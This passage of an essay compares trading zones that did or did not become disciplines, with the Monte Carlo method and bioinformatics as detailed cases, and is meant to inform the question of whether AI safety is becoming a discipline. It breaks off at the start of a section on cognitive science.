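# Trading zones that did or did not become disciplines, and what they suggest for AI safety

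## What a trading zone is, and how to tell that one has become a discipline

A trading zone is a setting in which groups with different languages and aims coordinate their work locally without agreeing on its wider meaning. The historian of science Peter Galison developed the idea at the end of the 1980s to explain how different kinds of physicists work together, and other scholars have since applied it to fields as different as biochemistry and water management. Some trading zones end with the project that brought people together, while others grow into disciplines, meaning fields that train, hire and judge their own members.

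Bioinformatics, cognitive science, cognitive neuroscience, nanotechnology, and science and technology studies all began as trading zones, but not all of them became disciplines. AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, now brings together people from machine learning, philosophy, computer security and public policy. Comparing it with the older fields may help us judge whether it is becoming a discipline, but only if we define "discipline" strictly enough that a field can fail to qualify.

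### The problem Galison set out to solve

Twentieth-century philosophers of science gave two rival accounts of how science holds together. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s, including Rudolf Carnap, thought that theories change while observations, stated in a common language, accumulate. Their critics in the 1950s and 1960s, above all Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, argued that theory shapes what scientists observe. On that view, a change of theory also changes the meaning of the observations, so scientists on opposite sides of a revolution cannot fully translate one another's claims, a problem Kuhn called incommensurability.

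Galison's *Trading Zone* describes modern physics as three subcultures: theory, experiment and instrument making. Each has its own journals, meetings and standards of proof, and each changes at its own pace. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, spectroscopists kept measuring spectra. Galison compares this to brickwork, where the joints in one row do not line up with those in the next. When one tradition breaks with its past, continuity in the others holds physics together.

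But this made the translation problem worse, as Galison recalls in *Trading with the Enemy* (2010). The more independent he made the subcultures, the harder it was to explain how they talked to each other. He writes that he had wanted a stone wall and had got plywood that was coming apart. Kuhn had identified scientific communities by their shared beliefs about what exists, how one can know it and what laws it obeys. By that test, experimenters and theorists working in the same year were as foreign to each other as Newton's followers were to Einstein's.

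Anthropologists who study trade between different peoples have found that the two sides can trade without agreeing on what the things they exchange mean. Some peasants in Colombia's Cauca Valley hold a hidden banknote during a child's baptism, believing that the note receives the blessing and will later return to its owner with other notes. The landowner's shop accepts the same note as ordinary money. The two sides disagree about what money is, but they can still buy and sell eggs because they only need to agree on the exchange itself.

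Physicists did much the same with the mass of the electron in the early 1900s. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought it came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, while Einstein started from the measurement of space and time with clocks and rulers. Yet both camps accepted that experiments on fast electrons in electric and magnetic fields could decide between their theories, and Lorentz conceded defeat when an early set of results contradicted his. Feyerabend had allowed that scientists might appear to share an experiment because they switched very quickly between theories. Galison looked for signs of such switching in the theorists' published and unpublished work and found none. The theorists agreed about a limited set of actions and results without settling their other differences.

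Galison borrows two terms from linguistics to describe what happens when such trade continues. A pidgin is a reduced language that two groups make up for a limited exchange. A creole is a language rich enough that newcomers can train in it from the start. Galison counts diagrams, computer code and circuit components as parts of these languages, because they too are combined according to rules. This is a broad use of "language", but it lets him ask what each side leaves out when it addresses the other.

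### From bomb calculations to a field of research

Galison's fullest example is the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to simulate processes too complicated to calculate directly. *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* traces it to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The designers needed to know how neutrons scatter and split nuclei inside a bomb's core, and how they escape from it. Experimenters could not probe the core in enough detail, and theorists could not write down a solution to their equations. The hydrogen bomb was even harder to study, because no laboratory could produce a controlled fusion reaction.

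The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann proposed sampling instead. Ulam and the physicist Nicholas Metropolis explained the principle in 1949 with the card game solitaire: calculating the chance that a game will come out is hopeless, but one can play a large number of games and count the successes. For neutrons, the calculation begins with the probability λ that a neutron travels a distance d through a material without a collision:

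λ = 10^(−fd)

Here f depends on the material and on the neutron's speed. The computer draws a random λ between 0 and 1 and calculates the distance the neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, d = −log₁₀(λ)/f. If f is 0.1 per centimetre, a draw of 0.5 gives about 3 centimetres and a draw of 0.01 gives 20. Further draws determine whether the nucleus deflects the neutron, absorbs it, or splits and releases more neutrons. After simulating enough neutrons, the designers can see whether the chain reaction grows or dies out.

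The first exchanges consisted largely of leaving things out. In January 1948 Alston Householder, a physicist at the Oak Ridge laboratory, wrote to ask von Neumann how a fixed procedure could turn one starting number into an infinite random sequence. Von Neumann answered that it could not. His procedure squared an eight-digit number, kept the middle eight digits and squared those, and any finite machine doing this must eventually repeat itself. He needed only a few thousand numbers, and he replaced the mathematical concept of randomness with two checks, that the digits turned up about equally often and that near neighbours showed no correlation. The Los Alamos physicist Robert Richtmyer simplified the physics. Von Neumann's scheme included a material for slowing neutrons, as in a reactor, and Richtmyer pointed out that the laboratory's own problems didn't need it.

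Galison moves quickly from these plans to the hydrogen-bomb calculations of 1949. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, fills in the missing year from flow diagrams, program code and the machine's log book. The first computerized Monte Carlo simulation ran in April and May 1948 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer at a US Army laboratory. It covered seven problems and left more than 20,000 punched cards to interpret. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, seems to have been mainly responsible for diagramming and coding it, although her formal education in mathematics had ended at boarding school. Galison mentions her only in a list of early programmers. Her case adds to his account because the other traders each had a parent discipline, an established field that supplied their methods and that they could return to. She had none, and her expertise was in the new work itself.

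In 1948 and 1949 statisticians, more mathematicians and electrical engineers joined in, and conferences carried the method beyond the secret laboratories. The participants never agreed on what it was; as Galison puts it, "practice proceeded while interpretation collapsed." Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, held that nature is random, so a simulation copies it more directly than a differential equation can. Many statisticians saw a sampling technique they already knew. The applied mathematicians John Hammersley and Keith Morton called it a "last-ditch resource" in 1954. Still, people from these professions learned to make and test pseudorandom numbers and to use the same techniques for reducing statistical error. In one of these, importance sampling, the simulator sends extra neutrons toward the place of interest, such as where people stand behind a reactor shield, and corrects for the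 surplus afterwards. These shared procedures, separated from each profession's reasons for using them, were the pidgin.

By the 1960s the method had its own theorems, journals and experts, and a researcher could spend a career on it without belonging to another field. Galison calls that a creole. But decades later, physicists were still arguing over whether to award doctorates to students who had "only" simulated experiments. So a creole can support a good deal of research while its speakers still depend on others for degrees and standing.

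Not every pidgin gets that far. Galison gives the example of "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build after 1945 but that more or less vanished. He speculates that a pidgin may last longer when three or more groups use it, because no single group can then absorb it back into its own language.

### Zones that do not need a new language

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and their colleague Michael Gorman argued in 2007 that a successful trading zone need not end in a creole, although Galison's examples can leave that impression. They sorted trading zones into four types by whether the groups cooperate freely or under coercion, and whether they become one homogeneous culture or remain heterogeneous.

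In an inter-language zone, the groups cooperate and merge into a culture with a new language, as in biochemistry. In a fractionated zone, they cooperate but stay distinct, connecting through shared objects or people who can talk to both sides. In a subversive zone, a stronger group's language and practices gradually replace those of a weaker one. In an enforced zone, a stronger group makes a weaker one serve its purposes while the two cultures stay apart.

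Only the inter-language zone produces a new shared language. The subversive zone also ends in a single culture, but that culture uses the winning side's existing language. A collaboration can also change type over time or contain smaller zones of another type. A trading zone that never becomes a discipline has therefore not necessarily failed. Galison takes an example from Boyd Fuller's work on the dispute over water in the Florida Everglades. Regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests did not need a new discipline to negotiate over a limited set of water-management recommendations, even though they could not reconcile their values.

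A trading zone's position on the coercion axis does not determine the direction of influence, because the less powerful group can still influence the more powerful one. Physicists controlled the American radar programme during the Second World War and had much more prestige than the radio engineers. Yet the theorist Julian Schwinger learned from the engineers to replace a complicated component with a simple one that has the same inputs and outputs, and he used this method in his later, Nobel-winning work on quantum electrodynamics.

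People who can talk to both sides have what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a specialty without being able to practise it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, insist that reading cannot replace long immersion among practitioners, because much of what experts know is which papers are out of date and which problems are worth working on. They cite Collins's view that he, a sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, would be more likely to recognise a relevant problem than a graduate student who knew only the textbook techniques.

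Scholars disagree about how much a person with interactional expertise shares with the specialists. Galison treats this expertise as fluency in a simplified register, close to a pidgin. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte treat it as full command of the specialty's language, including its frame of meaning, which pidgin speakers do not need. On this stricter reading, fluency may take years of immersion, which somebody would have to fund.

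### Why a new idea is not enough

An older argument about how sciences begin centres on payment. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) asked why experimental psychology took off in Germany in the late nineteenth century when similar ideas were available in Britain and France. (This is Randall Collins, not the Collins known for the theory of expertise.) They argued that the ideas for a new science are usually available for a long time and in several places, but lead to sustained growth only where people can also see them as the basis for a new occupation, a paid role with its own identity.

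In nineteenth-century German universities, physiology had high prestige but few openings for ambitious younger men, while philosophy had chairs to fill but less scientific standing. A physiologist who moved into philosophy could keep his status by applying laboratory methods to questions about the mind. Ben-David and Collins called this role hybridization. Wilhelm Wundt, who trained in medicine and physiology, took a chair of philosophy at Leipzig and opened his psychology laboratory there in 1879.

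They also sorted the people involved by generation. Forerunners worked on the subject before it was a field and left no line of students who thought of themselves as psychologists. Founders came from other fields and trained such students. Followers learned the subject from the founders. The scheme is easy to apply elsewhere, and a British survey of bioinformatics has used it. But it is based on psychology alone, and historians have criticized how the original article treated Wundt.

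Galison's story is about language and this one is about jobs, but a creole involves both. Klein, in *A Conceptual Vocabulary of Interdisciplinary Science*, describes a creole zone as one whose members develop "a new hybrid role and professional identity". Monte Carlo fits that description. By 1971 the nuclear physicist Lew Kowarski was describing a new kind of scientist, neither theoretician nor data-taker, who specialised in using computers to process data. The psychology case adds a reason to doubt that such a role appears by itself once the language is rich enough.

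### Five markers and three conditions

To compare fields, one needs signs of a discipline that an outsider can check. Five will serve as markers:

- The field has its own journals and society, run by its members.
- Universities award degrees in the field's name, beyond optional courses inside another degree.
- Employers offer posts in the field's name, including some that last longer than a grant.
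- Programmes in different places teach much the same core material.
- The field's own members decide what counts as good work, and their verdict does not need confirmation from a parent discipline.

The last is the hardest to observe and probably the most important. Monte Carlo had journals early on, but the quarrel over doctorates shows that people outside the field were still judging its practitioners.

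This report tests three conditions that may turn a trading zone into a discipline: shared instruments, funded hybrid positions and common stakes. A shared instrument is a device, dataset, database or software tool, such as ENIAC, that all sides of the exchange need for their work. It could help form a discipline because people who use the same tool acquire common words for what it does and common criteria for a good result. But a shared object alone may not be enough, since, as Galison remarks, "a collection is not a discipline." Amateur naturalists and professionals in California built up a collection of plants and animals that several kinds of specialist used for their own purposes, and no new field came of it.

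A hybrid position is a paid post or fellowship whose holder has to work in two parent disciplines at once. Wundt's chair was in effect a hybrid position, though nobody had designed it as one. Such posts give their holders time for the years of immersion that interactional expertise requires, and they give founders somewhere to train followers.

A common stake is a result that every side needs and none can reach alone. For the builders of wartime radar, the stake was air defence. A stake can also be very small, and it need not be an emergency. Around 1990 two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer to count curves of a certain type and got 2,682,549,425. Physicists working on string theory, using methods the mathematicians could not follow, got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their program, and the corrected figure matched the physicists'. Each side now had a reason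 to learn what the other was doing, and joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed, though no government had ordered the exchange.

This reasoning risks being circular because hybrid positions look much like the field's own posts. A careless reader could count the same professorship as both a cause of the discipline and proof that it exists. The other conditions have a milder form of this problem. An established society may build the database that everyone later remembers as the field's origin, and followers may credit the founders with a common purpose they never had. To avoid this, a condition counts only if it was in place before the markers appeared. If funders set up a fellowship scheme for a field that already has degrees and journals, the scheme is a result of the field's success.

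The rule can only exclude causes, because something may come first and still make no difference. By 1948, before it had journals, Monte Carlo had a computer that all sides needed, people paid to work across fields, and a weapon that no single profession could design. Because all three conditions were present from the start, we cannot tell from this case which of them was necessary.

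## Bioinformatics and how it gained its own journals, degrees and society

Bioinformatics is the use of computers to store, compare and interpret biological data, mainly the sequences of proteins and DNA. It is a better test of the three conditions than the Monte Carlo method because the conditions arrived at different times. Biologists had a shared instrument, a collection of sequences, in 1965, but hardly anyone held a hybrid position until the end of the 1980s, and the Human Genome Project, which came closest to a common stake, began in 1990. We can therefore ask how far the field developed with the shared instrument but without the other two conditions.

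### A printed atlas and an alignment program

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, and its sequence is their order. In the early 1960s chemists read a sequence by splitting off one amino acid at a time, usually one a day. Doolittle (2010), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics in Protein Evolution*, recalls getting blood from the San Diego Zoo to sequence two pieces of a clotting protein in hoofed mammals, mostly 16 to 21 amino acids long. Without a computer, he lined up the sequences by eye and worked out which amino acids had changed as the species diverged.

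As Hagen notes in *The origins of bioinformatics* (2000), computers became important in molecular biology a decade before anyone could sequence DNA. Margaret Dayhoff and Robert Ledley, of the National Biomedical Research Foundation in the United States, wrote a program that helped chemists work out proteins from their sequencing results. In 1965 Dayhoff and her colleagues published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*. The 95-page book had 65 proteins according to *Application of artificial intelligence in life science*, or about 50 according to Doolittle. By 1978 the foundation was selling 1,069 sequences on a magnetic tape for $50. From 1984 researchers could search the collection over a telephone line, according to *GSA and BIGD*. Two years later Amos Bairoch, a graduate student in Geneva, started another collection, Swiss-Prot, and added notes on each protein's function by hand.

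Two proteins with very similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor and often have similar functions. A biologist studying a new protein therefore looks for known proteins that resemble it. To compare two sequences, biologists write one above the other and leave a gap wherever either seems to have gained or lost an amino acid. In 1970 Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published a method that let a computer find the best places for the gaps.

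Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, makes a small example. It has two kinds of chain, α and β. In humans the α chain begins V L S P and the β chain V H L T P, each letter standing for one amino acid. Suppose that a matching pair of letters scores +1, a mismatch −1 and a gap −1. The computer writes one sequence down the side of a grid and the other along the top. In each cell it enters F(i, j), the best possible score for aligning the first i letters of one sequence with the first j letters of the other. In the simplest modern version of the method, that score is the largest of three numbers:

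- F(i−1, j−1) + 1 if the two letters match, or F(i−1, j−1) − 1 if they do not
- F(i−1, j) − 1, which puts a gap in the top sequence
- F(i, j−1) − 1, which puts a gap in the side sequence

| | – | V | H | L | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| **V** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| **L** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **S** | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **P** | −4 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

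The bottom right cell gives the best total, 1. Retracing the choices that led there gives the alignment:

α: V – L S P

β: V H L T P

The alignment has three matches, one mismatch and one gap. For two proteins of 300 amino acids, the grid has about 90,000 cells. A computer can fill them quickly, although it could never list all the possible alignments.

A computer scientist sees this as a problem of finding the best path through a grid, and can prove that the method finds it and then look for a faster one. A biologist sees the gap as an evolutionary hypothesis that one of the two chains has gained or lost an amino acid since they separated. The scores connect their work. A penalty of −1 for pairing S with T is arbitrary, and probably too harsh, because the two amino acids are chemically alike and often replace each other. Dayhoff used families of known proteins to estimate how often each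 replacement occurs, and turned the estimates into a table of scores that programs still use. The computer scientist needed those numbers, and the biologist needed the computer scientist's method because nobody could do the search by hand.

Neither side had to share the other's aims. David Searls, a computational biologist who helped found the field's main conference, remembers that specialists in string algorithms at first took examples from biology for the introductions to their papers, then went on to prove theorems. This is trade in Galison's sense, and it could continue for a long time without producing a discipline. Doolittle says bioinformatics came of age in the late 1980s, more than twenty years after the first *Atlas*.

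### From a mailing list to a society

Lawrence Hunter took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Yale in 1988, with a program for diagnosing lung tumours. The work depressed him because almost all the patients died within months, whatever the diagnosis. *The Roots of Bioinformatics in ISMB* (Gibson, 2012) describes how he came to biology instead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was competing with the Department of Energy for control of the Human Genome Project, the plan to sequence all human DNA. The department already ran GenBank, the main DNA database, at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Monte Carlo method began. To show that it too had computing skills, the NIH hired Hunter in March 1989 as one of the first computer scientists at its National Library of Medicine.

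Hunter had trouble finding anyone in either field who did this kind of work, so he built a database of artificial intelligence researchers interested in molecular biology. He used it to choose the guests for a 36-person workshop, which Gibson dates to November 1991 and the society's own history dates to 1992. The attendees decided they needed a journal, a conference, a summer school and a scientific society because, as Hunter put it, "That's what a 'real field' has." This is a reason to treat the first of the five markers with caution. The founders knew what a discipline looks like from outside and set out to build one, so a society and a journal may reflect ambition as much as maturity.

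At the meetings of the time, biologists and computer scientists disagreed about which problems were hard. In a history published by ISCB, the society he later founded, Hunter recalls that biologists thought building a data warehouse was overwhelming, while computer scientists thought it trivial. When computer scientists lectured on piecing a DNA sequence together from fragments, biologists stood up to tell them they had missed the hard part.

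The first conference on Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology (ISMB), in July 1993, drew a couple of hundred people and needed an overflow room. Biologists mostly invite their conference speakers, while computer scientists have referees select from submitted papers and publish the ones they accept. The organisers chose refereeing. In 1993 the referees accepted 52 of 69 papers. By 2005 the field had its own referees, at least for this conference, and they accepted 56 of 428.

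The International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB) began largely as a place to keep conference money. Each ISMB meeting left a surplus for the next, and the organisers passed it on by cheque from one university to another until the sums made everyone uneasy. At the 1996 meeting they considered becoming a special interest group inside an existing society, either the Association for Computing Machinery or a federation of experimental biologists. Either choice would have made the new field a branch of one of its parent disciplines, so they decided that an interdisciplinary field needed an independent body with balanced links to all of them. Hunter took a $30,000 cheque from bank to bank in Bethesda, giving his cabin in the woods as the official address, until one let him open an account. The society was formally founded on 18 June 1997.

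*The International Society for Computational Biology 10th Anniversary* (2007), by the society's first three presidents, Hunter, Altman and Bourne, reports that in 1996 fewer than six programmes offered a doctorate in bioinformatics, the NIH had not yet funded any institutional training in it, and no journal had "bioinformatics" in its name. The field did already have a journal, *Computer Applications in the Biosciences*, which had been appearing since 1985. It changed its name to *Bioinformatics* in 1998 and became the society's official journal that year.

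The computer scientists were also divided among themselves. ISMB came out of artificial intelligence, while another conference, Research in Computational Molecular Biology (RECOMB), came out of the theory of algorithms. Hunter remembers "a certain amount of mutual disdain". RECOMB people thought the ISMB crowd lacked rigour, and ISMB people thought RECOMB proved theorems that no biologist would ever use. The two conferences had separate sponsors and could easily have formed separate societies. In 1996 David States, speaking for the ISMB organisers, invited leading RECOMB researchers onto the new society's board, arguing that the community was too small to split. The society later promoted both conferences and negotiated discounts for members, and new graduate programmes taught both approaches. Many researchers now attend both conferences. This history fits Galison's guess that a trade among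 three groups lasts longer than one between two, though a single case is weak evidence.

The society soon had a choice of journals and disagreed over which to support. In 2004 its board voted narrowly to leave *Bioinformatics*, which paid it royalties, for the new *PLOS Computational Biology*, which was free to read. *Bioinformatics* became an official journal again in 2009, and the partnership with PLOS ended in 2019. In 2020 the society agreed to co-own another journal, *Bioinformatics Advances*.

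### What the Human Genome Project paid for

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to find all human genes and sequence all human DNA. It gave people who worked on sequences a deadline and far more data than anyone could examine by hand. GenBank still held fewer than 200,000 DNA sequences in 1996, but that year researchers completed the yeast genome and the company Affymetrix sold its first DNA chip, a device that measures the activity of many genes at once. The project's leaders wrote in their plan for 1998 to 2003 that demand for people who could work between biology and fields such as computer science greatly exceeded supply.

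The German research ministry also used the project as its main argument for supporting bioinformatics in the early 1990s, according to Chen, Hofestädt and Taubert (2019) in *Integrative Bioinformatics*. The German Research Foundation then offered grants to faculties that set up degree courses, and the national computer science society defined a curriculum.

The genome may not have been a common stake from the start. Richard Lathrop, another of ISMB's founders, recalls that many biologists were "rabidly opposed" to the genome project because they expected it to take money from small laboratories. People in the field often speak of a shotgun marriage between biology and computer science, and one biologist told *Nature* that the US National Science Foundation had held the gun. Others remember the two fields coming together naturally. The genome seems to have been a stake first for the agencies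 and a minority of scientists, and to have become a common one as the data and money spread.

Surprisingly little of that money went to research in bioinformatics itself. In *Bioinformatics*, Stephan and Black of Georgia State University described a keyword search of more than 25,000 active NIH research grants in the late 1990s. They found computational biology in 96 standard grants and 11 grants for new investigators. Six of the National Science Foundation's roughly 400 active early-career awards in 1996 were directly related to computational biology. Funders put their targeted money into training instead.

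The best documented hybrid positions are the postdoctoral fellowships that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private charity, and the Department of Energy jointly funded from 1995. *Winners of Sloan Postdoctoral Fellowships Announced* (2001), in Human Genome News, reports that the program offered up to ten fellowships a year to move people into computational molecular biology from physics, mathematics, computer science, chemistry and related fields. Each fellow spent two years in a molecular biology laboratory under a senior scientist. The foundation's *1999 Annual Report* (1999) budgets $100,000 per fellowship, including overheads, and lists nine new fellows, so a year's intake cost about $900,000. Four of the nine had doctorates in physics, and the rest came from mathematics, mechanical engineering, computer science, computational science and ecological genetics.

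Stephan and Black's figures help explain why funders moved physicists into biology rather than simply retraining biologists. When the University of Pennsylvania advertised two postdoctoral positions in computational biology, more than 200 people applied, but the programme's director considered fewer than a handful qualified because the others knew so little mathematics. Computer scientists knew enough mathematics but had little reason to move, since in 1995 those one or two years past their doctorate earned a median of $54,000, against $30,400 in the life sciences. This pay gap may be why only one of the nine fellows in 1999 had a doctorate in computer science.

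Formal training was still small. In March 1999 Stephan and Black identified 21 American programmes, some of them informal, and got data from 16:

| Level | Programmes | Students or fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 3 | 23 |
| Master's | 5 | 35 |
| Doctorate | 9 | 86 |
| Postdoctoral | 7 | about 25 |

Eight of the nine doctoral programmes had outside support, from sources such as the National Science Foundation and the Sloan and Keck foundations. At the time the country had about 194 doctoral programmes in biochemistry and molecular biology.

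The demand came mainly from industry. The journal *Science* carried 209 advertisements for posts in the field in 1996 and 354 in 1997, and firms made up about 63% of the advertisers in both years. Of 42 trainees whose first jobs Stephan and Black could trace, seven went to academic institutions and one to a government-sponsored one. The drug company SmithKline Beecham also hired people who were building the field, including Searls and Chris Rawlings, who became the society's first vice-president. This gave bioinformatics a labour market before it had many departments, but each professor who left was one fewer to train students. (The Sloan Foundation paid $9,015 for the study of trainees' jobs, so a funder with an interest in the shortage also paid for part of the evidence of it.)

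Universities were slow to respond because nobody in them had much to gain. A research grant rewards one professor, but a training grant requires several departments to cooperate, often across different colleges. Those departments had to agree on who would get the new posts and who would judge the new hires for tenure. Life science departments also grow more with research funding than with the job market for their graduates.

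Hunter's post and the genome project both came before the conference and the society, so both could have contributed to them. The Sloan fellowships can't have produced the conference, which was already two years old when they began, or Carnegie Mellon University's bachelor's degree in computational biology, which had been offered since 1989. They did come before the society and most of the doctoral programmes, and they probably helped to supply people who could teach in those programmes. Finding out how much they helped would require following the fellows' careers.

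### Discipline or service?

Two leading practitioners, Ouzounis and Valencia, already wrote of "the birth of a discipline" in *Early bioinformatics* (2003). Bartlett, Lewis and Williams, sociologists at Cardiff University, surveyed people in the field online in 2010 and 2011 to find out whether they agreed, and reported the results in *Generations of interdisciplinarity in bioinformatics* (2016). They invited about 1,000 scientists whom they had identified as involved in bioinformatics at research-intensive British universities, and 326 completed the 38 questions.

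Of the 309 respondents who named the main focus of their department or centre, 64 (20.7%) said bioinformatics, 97 (31.4%) said biology and 38 (12.3%) said computer science. Asked which disciplines best described their own work, with more than one answer allowed, 190 (61.5%) chose bioinformatics. So most respondents saw their work as bioinformatics, but most of them worked in departments with a different main focus. Judged by whether it had its own posts, bioinformatics was only partly a discipline in 2011.

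Opinion about its status was just as divided. 47.6% of respondents agreed that bioinformatics was a distinct discipline, and 27.3% disagreed. The article gives identical figures for whether it was a service, which could be coincidence or a slip. Respondents could consistently agree with both, since a field can do research and also run analyses for others. Some British researchers call people who pursue their own questions "bioinformaticists" and those who provide a service "bioinformaticians". Respondents who called the field a service may also have been complaining about it.

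The sociologists then used ordered logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a respondent shifts the odds of agreeing while the others stay constant. Each step up a nine-step scale from doctoral student to professor lowered the odds of calling bioinformatics a discipline by about 10%, so a professor's odds were a little under half a student's. Respondents who described their work as biology had about 0.6 times other respondents' odds of calling the field a discipline, and those who described their work as bioinformatics had about 0.6 times the odds of calling the field a service. Respondents who thought a medical background especially important for the work were more likely to call the field a service.

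Bartlett and colleagues interpret these results partly as a difference between forerunners, founders and followers, who took their first degrees before, during and after the genome project respectively. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than they imply. When respondents graduated had no clear relation to whether they called the field a discipline. The odds of calling it a service, compared with those for people who graduated before the project, were about 0.7 times as high for people who graduated during it and 0.6 times as high for those who graduated afterwards. But on an ordinary two-sided test, the published statistics give p-values of roughly 0.10 and 0.16, and the youngest group had only 33 respondents. The result for seniority is firmer, but it may reflect career stage more than generation. Doctoral students have good reason to hope that the field will become a discipline,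 and may hope so less once they hold a chair in biology.

All these figures come from people who chose to answer the survey. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample cannot show how common an opinion is, and argue that it is better suited to finding how opinions relate to backgrounds. But those relations could also be distorted if resentment about status made some groups more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence of a divided field, but not of a nearly even split.

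*Hidden in the Middle* (Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson, 2016) documents bioinformaticians' resentment, drawing on the survey's written comments and 31 interviews at five British universities between 2004 and 2009. In the life sciences, the first and last authors on a paper get most of the credit, and bioinformaticians were usually listed in the middle. One lecturer complained that universities urge staff to work in interdisciplinary teams but count only first or last authorship for promotion. A research fellow said that collaborators sometimes "forget" to list him or her at all. Another respondent, who had contributed to several papers in *Nature* and *Science*, was still told that success would require "real experiments".

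The parent disciplines also reward different things. A manager at a funding body told Lewis and colleagues that biologists earn credit from journal papers, computer scientists from conference talks, and bioinformaticians from software they release for others to use. A biology department head who hires a mixed team may find that half its members produce work biologists consider worthless. One lecturer in both a mathematics and a biology department counted as a biologist in the national assessment of university research. Biologists had more power because they sat on most of the funding panels and their laboratories produced the data.

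This bears on whether the field has its own standards of judgement. Bioinformaticians refereed one another's papers at ISMB, but biologists often decided their promotions and grants. Middle authorship alone does not show that a field isn't a discipline. Statistics is a discipline, yet Lewis and colleagues point out that statisticians also often do the central analysis of a medical paper without being named as authors. Statisticians, however, can usually return to a statistics department, where colleagues value a new method for its own sake, whereas four fifths of the British respondents did not work in a place that focused mainly on bioinformatics.

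The founders had disagreed from the beginning about whether to describe their work as a service to biology. Russ Altman, the society's second president, told Gibson that he avoided the word "service" because too many biologists would treat computing people as subordinates. Lathrop was willing to call computation a "handmaiden" to molecular biology. Gibson suggests that Lathrop was speaking of methods and Altman of people, and one can accept that an algorithm serves biology without accepting that its inventor serves biologists. Altman considers running existing software on someone's data a service, but when a problem needs a new method, he considers the person who invents it a colleague.

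### Software that does the analysis

Bioinformatics is now secure by outward measures such as its conference, society and degrees. ISMB, which is still the field's largest conference according to the University of Maryland's CBCB, met in Washington in July 2026. The society claims over 3,200 members on one page of its website and over 2,500 on another, but even the lower figure is about twice the 1,200 it had in 2007. Carnegie Mellon added a master's degree in 1999 and, with the University of Pittsburgh, a doctorate in 2005, according to *The development and application of bioinformatics core competencies to improve bioinformatics training*.

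The field also has a more or less agreed core of training. A task force of the society drew up a list of competencies for people in the field, and *A Report of the Curriculum Task Force of the ISCB Education Committee* (Welch, Schwartz and Lewitter, 2012) describes its early work. *Bioinformatics core competencies for undergraduate life sciences education* reports that universities in the United States, Britain, Australia and Africa have used the list to establish or revise their programmes. The task force asked the directors of core facilities, which run analyses for other laboratories, what graduates lacked, so employers on the service side of the field helped to define what its members learn.

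But biologists are learning it too. Carnegie Mellon requires all students in its general biology degree to study computational biology. When *PLOS Computational Biology* turned ten, its founders wondered what would become of such a journal once every biologist was a computational biologist. *Another 10 years of PLOS Computational Biology*, a July 2026 commentary, returns to the question. It predicts that the growing volume of data will keep the field growing, while coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) change how people work in it.

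Artificial intelligence has already settled one of the field's central problems, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Since the 1990s researchers have tested their prediction methods in CASP, a regular blind trial using proteins whose structures the entrants have not seen. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, from the company DeepMind, beat every other entry by so much that Greener (2026), in *Where next for structural bioinformatics?*, first suspected a fault in the script he was using to sort the results. He then wondered where this left his field, and his answer is that researchers can now ask what they can learn from large numbers of accurate structures. The episode counts in favour of bioinformatics as a discipline in one respect, because its members had built a test that everyone accepted, even when a technology company won. It also showed that an outside group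 with enough skill and computing power could take over a problem on which many bioinformaticians had built careers.

Language models and agents reach further, into everyday data analysis. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*, from October 2026, observes that bioinformatics is especially suited to end-to-end automation because it needs no physical experiments. A September 2025 review, *Streamline automated biomedical discoveries with agentic bioinformatics*, finds that agents already replace human workflows in some cases. But *Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence*, published in May 2026, argues that experts remain essential because AI cannot judge biological meaning or check whether a result is scientifically valid. On this view, their role moves from running analyses to designing and overseeing them. That may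 describe the present division of labour well enough, but the argument depends on what AI cannot do, so it has to be rechecked with each generation of models.

The sociologists foresaw part of this before the new tools existed. Bartlett, Penders and Lewis (2017), in *Bioinformatics*, noted that when a method becomes reliable enough to run as software, people come to depend on it but stop noticing its developers and the expertise inside it. They expected the field to remain part discipline and part service. Some of the founders they interviewed did not want a separate discipline and preferred bioinformatics to remain one of biologists' ordinary tools.

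Altman's dividing line suggests that an AI agent able to run standard software on a biologist's data will compete first with the staff of core facilities, and only later, if at all, with people who invent methods. If the service work shrinks, those who remain will have a stronger claim to be a discipline. But their students may find fewer jobs, since the degree programmes grew largely to meet demand for people to analyse others' data.

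## Cognitive science and the dispute over whether it failed

Cognitive science is the study of the mind as a system that represents and processes information. Its founders started a journal in 1977 and a society in 1979, eighteen years before bioinformaticians had a society. In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Núñez, Allen and colleagues concluded that the field had never become coherent and that psychology had largely absorbed it. Eleven commentaries responded in a special issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's second journal. Rafael Núñez works in a cognitive science department, so the dispute was within the field.

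The dispute over whether cognitive science failed conflated three separate claims, namely that the field has no unified theory, that one parent discipline dominates it, and that its degree programmes do not teach a common core. None of the five markers of a discipline requires a unified theory, but one of them is an agreed core of training. Dominance by one parent discipline matters if psychologists decide what counts as good cognitive science.

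### What the parent disciplines traded

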